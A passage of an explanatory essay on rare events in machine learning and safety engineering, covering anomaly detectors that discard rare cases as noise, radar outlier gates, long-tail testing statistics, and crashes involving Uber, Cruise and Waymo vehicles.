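Finally, someone has to identify the critical events, which Liu and Feng regard as a hard problem in itself. Crashes alone are not enough, because training also requires near misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of a trip that ends in a crash may also be uneventful.

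### Rare examples removed as noise

Training data usually contain some wrong labels and faulty readings, and engineers often try to remove them. One common method trains a model and discards the examples on which its error stays high. Another discards examples that lie far from all others.

Both can discard real attacks. In the log example, the model assigns a probability of 4.8% to the attack with evidence of 50 to 1, so its training loss is about 3 (−ln 0.048), compared with about 0.001 for a typical harmless record. The attack therefore looks like a labelling mistake even though its label is correct. If the engineers discard the 1% of the 10,000 records with the highest loss, all ten attacks could be among them.

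In *TailedCore*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in factory inspection and called it the trade-off between tail and noise. Their detectors divide images of normal products into small patches, convert the patches into features and store a selection. An image's anomaly score is the largest distance from any of its patches to the nearest stored one. A defect in the training images can therefore be stored as normal.

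The anomaly detector PatchCore stores image patches that are as different from one another as possible, which preserves rare products but also defects. SoftPatch first discards the 15% of patches most isolated from their neighbours, which removes defects along with most patches from rare products.

Jung and colleagues tested the detectors on two public collections of product images, MVTecAD and VisA. For each collection, they trained one detector on all the products, without labels showing which product was in each image. In the hardest test, 40% of the products kept all their training images and the rest kept one each. They also added images of defective items from the common products, making up 10% of the training set. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing defective products from normal ones.

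| Detector | MVTecAD, rare products | MVTecAD, common products | VisA, rare products | VisA, common products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.864 | 0.705 | 0.793 | 0.686 |
| SoftPatch | 0.607 | 0.975 | 0.526 | 0.942 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.833 | 0.803 |
| TailedCore | 0.935 | 0.958 | 0.830 | 0.941 |

SoftPatch did very well on common products but was close to chance on the rare ones in VisA. Without stored patches of a rare product, a detector flags every example of it as anomalous, whether or not it is defective.

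TailedCore, the new method, cleans the data as SoftPatch does and then adds back the images of rare products. It finds these by using a summary of each whole image to estimate how many training images show the same product. The summary depends heavily on which product is shown and barely changes if the product is scratched. On average across all tests, TailedCore missed 0.1% of the rare-product images and wrongly included 5% of the defective ones. A standard outlier detector using the same summaries missed 31% and wrongly included 58%.

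Not every method shows this trade-off. AnomalyCLIP, which relies on a model pretrained on general images and text, did about equally well on rare and common products, and slightly better than TailedCore on the rare products in VisA. TailedCore also assumes that every training image of a rare product is normal. If a product's only training image showed a defective item, TailedCore would store the defect as normal. The experiments didn't include this case.

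### An example that appears only once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why nobody can reliably tell useful rare examples from useless ones. He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles within the class of birds. Some subpopulations will appear exactly once in a training set.

Some subpopulations appear only once in a training set of n examples. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, the model will probably encounter more examples from it, so learning the single example is useful. If the subpopulation is far rarer, learning the example has almost no benefit. A single example doesn't show how common its subpopulation is, so a model can learn all the useful single examples only by also learning the useless ones, including some with wrong labels.

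To learn such an example, the model has to memorise its label. Feldman measures memorisation as

P(correct label | example in the training data) − P(correct label | example left out)

He then calculates how much a model's error increases if it doesn't memorise. He assumes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model fails to learn adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a model that learns none of these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible rate of about 15%.

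Experiments support the theory. In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman found that removing the memorised examples from image datasets made classifiers trained on the rest significantly less accurate. Some of those examples were outliers or mislabelled, and others were correct but unusual. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites its results as further support. According to the survey, memorisation can also do harm when many labels are wrong, and it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

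If Feldman is right, anything that limits memorisation will mostly harm performance on rare cases. His example is training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single record. On photographs of house numbers, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model without the protection.

Feldman's argument is weaker for very rare hazards. An event that occurs once in a million observations has a 5% chance of appearing among 50,000 examples. If it does appear, it contributes too little to average error for the theory to justify memorising it. The justification would have to be the harm the event could cause, which average error does not measure.

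The theory also concerns labelled examples. A monitor that learns from unlabelled data is more likely to miss the next attack if it has memorised an earlier one that went unnoticed, as with PatchCore's defects.

### Looking for rare examples

Another option is to have people check the rare examples. In 2022, researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo tried this with a detector that locates vehicles from laser measurements (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*). All the objects had the same label, "vehicle", so the researchers could not identify the rare ones by counting labels.

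Jiang and colleagues first trained a detector on the 10% of their recordings that had human labels. They then used a density model to find detected objects with unusual features. They modelled the detector's features instead of raw measurements to avoid the kind of failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found with house numbers. People labelled the rarest objects, a program labelled the rest, and the researchers retrained the detector.

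Recall was lower for rarer vehicles, even when the detector was trained on human labels for all the data. Jiang and colleagues used vehicles at least 7 metres long as a proxy for rare ones, since they made up less than 4% of the total. The table gives average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Data with human labels | All vehicles | Large vehicles |
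|---|---|---|
| 10% of recordings | 0.902 | 0.419 |
| The same, plus 3% of the remaining objects | 0.904 | 0.571 |
| The same, plus 6% of the remaining objects | 0.904 | 0.612 |
| All recordings | 0.895 | 0.602 |

Labelling an extra 3% improved the result for large vehicles by more than a third, while the overall figure hardly changed. (The paper reports a 31% gain because it uses a slightly higher starting value, 0.436, given elsewhere in the text.) An engineer who looked only at the overall figure would have concluded that the extra labels were a waste of money.

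The study also shows why a high error is a poor guide to which examples matter. When Jiang and colleagues chose objects by the detector's actual errors, average precision on large vehicles was 0.341, no better than the 0.355 from choosing at random. Many of the errors involved distant or partly hidden vehicles, which stay ambiguous however many examples the detector sees. Choosing objects on which several detectors disagreed gave 0.353, and excluding distant objects and those with few laser points raised this to 0.478.

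Some of the rarest objects were labelling mistakes, so density couldn't separate errors from useful rare examples either. That did less harm here because rare objects went to a person instead of being discarded. However, the method can only select objects that the first detector has found, so it would not help with a vehicle that the detector missed.

Once people have labelled some anomalies, training can use them more often. Wadhwa and Nath (2026), in *TripletAD*, train a network on groups of three examples, with at least one anomaly in every group. The network learns to place an example closer to another of its own kind than to one of the opposite kind. If 1% of the data are anomalies, each anomaly appears in about 100 groups in each pass through the data.

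One comparison tested seven methods on eight text and image datasets in which the share of anomalies had been reduced to 1%. TripletAD had the highest mean average precision, but it was only 0.244, compared with 0.215 for the next best method and about 0.01 for random scores. With 5% anomalies, TripletAD had scored 0.520, level with most of the other methods. The lower base rate alone accounts for part of the drop.

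In a test on speech recordings, Wadhwa and Nath removed anomalies from the training data but left the test data unchanged, which isolates the effect of having fewer examples. TripletAD's average precision fell from 0.394 with 43 training anomalies to 0.252 with 21 and 0.093 with 10. With 10, three of the other methods did slightly better than TripletAD.

Most of the benefit at 1% seems to come from showing the model anomalies more often, rather than from TripletAD's design. When Wadhwa and Nath gave the runner-up training batches that were half anomalies, its score rose from 0.215 to 0.251, slightly above TripletAD's. The evidence is thin, since the reduced test sets contained as few as nine anomalies. A rate of 1% is also high for computer security, where Axelsson's intrusions were 500 times rarer.

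## Filters that remove noise and sometimes real signals

Engineers also remove suspected noise from live data, often before a monitor computes any score. Ship-tracking radar picks up echoes from waves and birds, and a car that braked for every stray radar echo would be unsafe. These filters rely on typical properties of noise, such as appearing far from where the tracked object should be and soon disappearing, but a real danger can look the same for a second or two.

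### The outlier gate

A tracking filter estimates a moving object's position and speed. It predicts the object's next position from its past motion, compares the next reading with that prediction, and corrects its estimate if the two are close enough. This test is called a *gate*.

In two dimensions, with independent errors along and across the direction of travel, the gate calculates a squared distance:

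d² = (error along / standard deviation along)² + (error across / standard deviation across)²

The standard deviations include the uncertainty of both the prediction and the sensor. If the errors follow bell curves, the probability that a correct reading has a d² above some threshold g is exp(−g/2). A gate that rejects 1% of correct readings therefore has g = −2 ln 0.01, or about 9.21. Losing a correct reading does little harm if the next one arrives soon.

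Suppose a harbour radar takes a reading every three seconds and is tracking a ferry that moves at 10 metres per second. The standard deviation is 8 metres in each direction. Just after one reading, the ferry hits a rock and stops almost at once. The filter expects it 30 metres further on, so for the next reading

d² = (30/8)² + 0² = 14.1

and the gate rejects it. An echo from a wave at the same spot would also score 14.1. The gate can't tell the two apart because it uses only the distance from the prediction, and the prediction assumes that the ferry keeps moving.

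After rejecting a reading, a simple filter keeps predicting as if the reading had never arrived. Three seconds later, it predicts that the ferry is 60 metres past the rock. Even if the standard deviation has grown to 12 metres because of the missing reading, d² is now 25, so the ferry's true position looks less plausible than before.

A wider gate would help, but it would also admit more noise. Even a gate that rejects only one good reading in 1,000 has a threshold of 13.8, which is too low for the ferry. A threshold of 16 would accept the reading, but the gate's area grows in proportion to the threshold, so about 74% more random echoes would get in. Each one can pull the track away from the real ferry.

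### Waiting for more readings

A wave's radar echo usually disappears by the next sweep, while a ferry aground on a rock stays in place. Many systems therefore use a *persistence rule*, which ignores a new object until it has appeared in several readings. If a false echo appears at a given spot in 1% of sweeps, independently each time, the chance that it appears in three given consecutive sweeps is one in a million.

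The rule can also miss real objects. If the radar detects a real object in 80% of sweeps, the chance of detecting it in all of the first three is only 51%. Requiring three detections in five sweeps raises the chance to 94% but also produces about ten times as many false detections.

Both rules cause a delay. The harbour radar needs at least six seconds after the first detection to collect two more. A car sensor that takes ten readings a second needs only 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres.

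Requiring a signal to persist doesn't help with false alarms that repeat. A road sign, a bridge or a metal plate in the road returns a steady echo to a car's radar, and a low-resolution radar may not distinguish an object in the lane from one above or beside it. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching, so a stationary object straight ahead is easy to identify because it approaches at the car's own speed. Some driver-assistance systems ignore or discount such returns. This prevents braking for bridges, but it can also prevent braking for a lorry that has broken down in the lane, which produces the same kind of return.

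Cars under partial automation have hit stationary objects. In January 2018, one hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. Two months later, another hit a crash attenuator, a barrier that cushions impacts, in Mountain View. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers the Mountain View crash. The fact that the obstacles were stationary doesn't prove that a filter removed them. The NTSB's probable cause for the Culver City crash included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

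### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the software's own records to reconstruct what it did.

The SUV used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software made a new prediction without using the earlier positions.

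| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
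| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

Uber's software kept each new reading but discarded an object's position history whenever it changed the object's class. An outlier gate instead discards the new reading and keeps the history. Two positions a second apart would have been enough to show that the woman was crossing the road, but after each change of class the software had only one, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

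The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB gives two slightly different explanations. In one passage, it attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk. In another, it says the software could recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing there. The software might still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

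In either case, the design didn't account for people crossing between junctions, even though this wasn't rare. Uber's operators had encountered such pedestrians during tests and trained for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object. The woman was also walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The software then detected an emergency, which its designers defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

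In an emergency, Uber's software delayed braking for one second, which was called *action suppression*. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If hard braking couldn't prevent it, the software was designed to sound an alert and begin slowing the SUV gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the speed of impact. In this crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

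The one-second delay was probably not the main fault, since predicting the pedestrian's path a few seconds earlier would have made much more difference. Judging by the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Because the software limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed more than a second to reach 7 m/s². Without the delay, and with permission to brake for an unavoidable impact, the SUV would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Also raising the limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber did later, would have reduced that to a little over 20 mph.

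### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It did not name the software as the probable cause. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

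The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against the inattention that reliable automation encourages. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also cited as factors the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

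Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are probably optimistic.

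The software's design depended on the operator, so these findings don't excuse it. The NTSB accepts that a momentary delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system expected to raise false alarms. It objects that the delay, combined with not braking for an unavoidable crash, removed protection that nothing else reliably replaced.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. Uber also removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's systems on. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The simulation shows that the changes address this crash, but it is weaker evidence about the next unfamiliar case because Uber's engineers already knew what had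 happened in this one.

The NTSB recommended that Uber's unit finish building a formal system for managing safety. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the agency closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had bought the unit.

### Braking for nothing

Uber was right to worry about false braking, because a car that stops for no reason can surprise the driver behind it. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to false braking, but false braking can cause the same kind of crash.

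The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated Tesla and Honda over unexpected braking. When NHTSA opened the Tesla case in February 2022, it had received 354 complaints in nine months about the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. By the time it closed the case on 29 June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists about 25,900 incidents from all sources, with no crashes or injuries.

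Tesla's software updates of February and March 2022 coincided with a decline in incidents, according to the trade publication The Brake Report. The publication also mentions Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch is a less convincing explanation for the decline, since most of the nine months of complaints that prompted the investigation came after it.

The Honda cases concern automatic emergency braking. In April 2024, NHTSA had 1,294 complaints about CR-Vs and Accords, with 31 alleging a crash and 50 an injury. Reports from other sources brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). In that document, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage.

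A second NHTSA file with the same title covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars, with 475 reports. NHTSA opened this analysis in January 2025. In December 2025, CarComplaints listed it as still pending, with no recall (*Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, 2025).

These are mostly allegations. Honda argued that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many customers complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or called it normal. The counts don't show how often the cars brake falsely per mile, or how many collisions the systems prevented. Without both figures, nobody can calculate whether a stricter filter would save more people than it harmed.

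Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but this is weak evidence that the same would hold on other roads. It had resumed testing on a one-mile loop with a maximum speed of 25 mph. At that speed, a car's braking distance is less than a third of what it is at 45 mph, so its software can wait longer before it has to brake hard.

### The ozone readings that NASA kept

The best-known story about a filter that removed a real signal is largely wrong. In the usual version, a NASA satellite recorded the Antarctic ozone hole, but the software discarded the low readings as errors, and NASA found them only after Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published the discovery in May 1985. The Lawrence Hall of Science repeats this version in *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, which teaches that NASA's scientists told their computer to ignore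 readings outside the expected range.

Friedrich Pukelsheim, a statistician who had heard the same story, asked NASA about it. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed the reply from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters explained that the software flagged doubtful readings and kept them. He traced the myth to a colleague who had not been working on the ozone data at the time and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

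The satellite made about 50 million ozone measurements a year, and some were bound to be wrong because of transmission errors or instrument faults. The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, which measure the total ozone overhead. McPeters knew of no reliable reading that low before 1983.

The flag also had a technical reason. The software calculated ozone from ultraviolet light, using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the software couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range.

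Data processing was about nine months behind, so the team didn't reach the readings for October 1983 until mid-1984. The number of flags then rose suddenly. After ruling out a fault in the satellite, the team compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station had measured about 300 units, while the satellite had measured fewer than 180.

The ground readings were wrong because the station's staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. But they matched what everyone expected, and the station had been reliable, so the team doubted its own data for several more months. New readings from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite data, and in December, five months before the British paper appeared, the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague.

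Better communication could have helped. In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin of the British team wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia about unusually low readings at Halley Bay and asked whether satellite data could confirm them. Staff there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that he contacted the satellite team in Maryland. The British readings were also missing from the international archive that the satellite team used.

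Much of this account comes from people whose work is criticised in the myth. However, Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) includes the summary submitted to the conference, which is better evidence than later memories. Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often repeated the myth himself, concluded that poor communication was more to blame than too much trust in software.

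Farman was more critical in an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's article. He claimed that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data without anyone looking at it, but he agreed that NASA had kept the readings and had known of the problem before his paper came out. The conference summary shows that the team was examining the readings by December 1984.

Because the team had kept the flagged readings, it could process them again. It had no measured profiles for such low ozone, so it extended the trend between the profiles for 250 and 200 units. Bhartia and McPeters report that the resulting map of the hole for 1 October 1983 shows the same basic pattern as a later one made with correct profiles.

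## Rare hazards in automated driving

The pedestrian in the Tempe crash was doing something common, and Uber had trained its operators for it. Developers of automated cars also worry about the *long tail*, the many kinds of event that are each so rare that a test fleet may never encounter them, but that together are not rare. Developers can check this claim about frequency against records of what their cars have encountered.

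### Estimating what a fleet hasn't met yet

Suppose a test fleet records 20 surprises, meaning events that its software handled badly. Seven involve roadworks, five involve fire engines and four involve animals. The other four are a mattress in the road, a fallen power line, a film set and a runaway shopping trolley. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind:

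probability of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events = 4/20 = 20%

When each of the 20 events is compared with the other 19, only the four one-offs, a fifth of the total, would have been new. Every other event has at least one more of the same kind in the record.

An estimate from 20 events is rough, and it depends on what counts as a separate kind of event. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case (the industry's term for an unusual situation that causes trouble). The child adds a new one-off to the record only if it is given a category separate from "pedestrians". A sensible rule is to group events that the same software fix would cover. The estimate also leaves out harm, so the trolley counts as much as the power line.

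### Why fixing surprises may not be enough

Koopman (2018) used two imaginary cases to show why the shape of the tail matters. In both, a car has one unsafe surprise per million miles, and the developer drives a billion test miles and then fixes every kind of surprise it has seen. The Good-Turing estimate can be added to his figures:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
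| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | None | About 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | About 0% | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Over 20 billion | 1.01 million |

The fixes remove almost all surprises in the first case and almost none in the second. Both cases have the same number of surprises per mile, so a developer can't use that rate to tell which case applies, but can use the number of surprises that occurred only once.

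A real fleet could lie in between. If half of its surprises came from 50 of the more common kinds and half from 50,000 of the very rare ones, the first billion miles of testing and fixing would double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles. The second billion would increase that distance by only about 1%, so early progress can be a poor guide to later progress.

In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman argued that a heavy-tailed distribution of rare hazards could defeat a development process that consists only of driving the vehicle and fixing each failure. He didn't claim to know the shape of the real distribution, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide.

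The argument's weakest assumption is that each fix handles only one kind of surprise. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane can avoid a mattress, a fridge or a fallen tree without having encountered one before. Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. However, the example also assumes, too optimistically, that a fix never creates a new fault.

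### The 275 million miles

Even if a fleet has never had a particular kind of accident, the miles it has driven can be used to estimate an upper limit on the accident's rate. If the accident has a small probability p per mile, the probability of driving N miles without one is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN equals −ln 0.05, which is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/N, a result known as the *rule of three*.

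In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The magazine article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three then gives the report's best-known figure:

miles needed = 3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million

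Even if automated cars drove 275 million miles without a death, that would show only that they are probably no worse than human drivers on average. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

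The calculation counts every mile as evidence about the same car. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's observation that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A software update breaks that assumption because a new version can have faults that the old one didn't.

### What the crash records show

Koopman's argument does not settle how much harm the remaining surprises cause. The largest public record comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Waymo (2026) compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

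| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. A count of 3 could occur by chance even if the true average were as high as about 8, but that would still be 84% below the human benchmark.

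In Koopman's example, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have met about 220. They had only about three serious crashes from all causes, so such surprises must be much rarer than in Koopman's example or nearly always end without serious injury. Rare hazards may therefore do less harm than the ordinary mistakes of human drivers, even if testing can't find them all.

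Other evidence supports a large reduction. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covered the first 56.7 million miles. In its summary of the study, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The best independent check is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. For that preprint, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers.

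The independent results vary more between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers only injury crashes and uses a benchmark adjusted for where in the city Waymo's cars drive most.

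Deaths remain harder to assess. Waymo's safety page combines them with serious injuries. Even if there had been no deaths in 220.6 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the death rate at 1.36 per 100 million miles, above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09. That benchmark is a national average and only a rough comparison for city streets, but the calculation shows that even a very large fleet's mileage provides little evidence about the rarest outcomes.

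The comparison also covers a limited range of conditions. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, none of the cities has much snow, and the figures don't fully account for the time of day. The cars used only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash.

Human crash records also don't show where an automated car's remaining hazards are. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash reports from all US operators by type. A much smaller share of these crashes than of human drivers' crashes involved only one vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the ratio was one to one. These figures don't measure how often automated cars crash.

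The preprint also gives an example of classification undercounting a rare category. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model classified only 7 of these that way, apparently because it followed the wording of the operators' written accounts. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end comparison.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

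On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
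|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet, but the software doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and later recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software identifies a side impact |
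| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on features such as the impact's location and apparent severity. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over. According to Cruise, a mapping error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

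Under the expected-loss rule, the car should have stayed where it was until someone had confirmed that nobody was underneath, even if a side impact had been by far the most likely explanation. Pulling over would have spared other drivers a short delay, but moving a car with a person underneath can kill that person. The software had tracked a pedestrian in the next lane seconds earlier, and a camera on the left side of the car showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving. It moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for anyone to respond.

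Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, but Koopman, citing the technical report, says the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. He also reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an event.

Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. A fault that rare could also have little effect on overall safety figures. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.44 serious crashes per million miles, while Cruise's estimate for the fault is equivalent to 0.01 to 0.1.

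Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and replaced it with a version that would have kept the car stationary after the collision. By then, California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise hadn't told regulators that the car had dragged a pedestrian when it met them the morning after the crash.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must usually stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software sometimes mistook a bus that was picking up children for one that needed to get past, concluded that the waiting car was blocking it, and moved the car on.

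The feature existed before the fault, which appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The millions of miles driven before that release therefore provided no evidence about the fault, which is the problem Strigini describes.

Waymo distributed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions, so the fault would not appear in crash figures. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents. Five came after Waymo's 5 November letter telling the district about software updates, although some of the cars may not have had the fix yet.

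The problem continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit. The investigation was still open in September 2026.

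Many of the situations behind recent robotaxi incidents, such as encounters with school buses, are too common to count as edge cases (Tech Brew, 2026). In Austin, the software requested help when it was uncertain, and a person gave the wrong answer.

### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped at or in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to steer around them.

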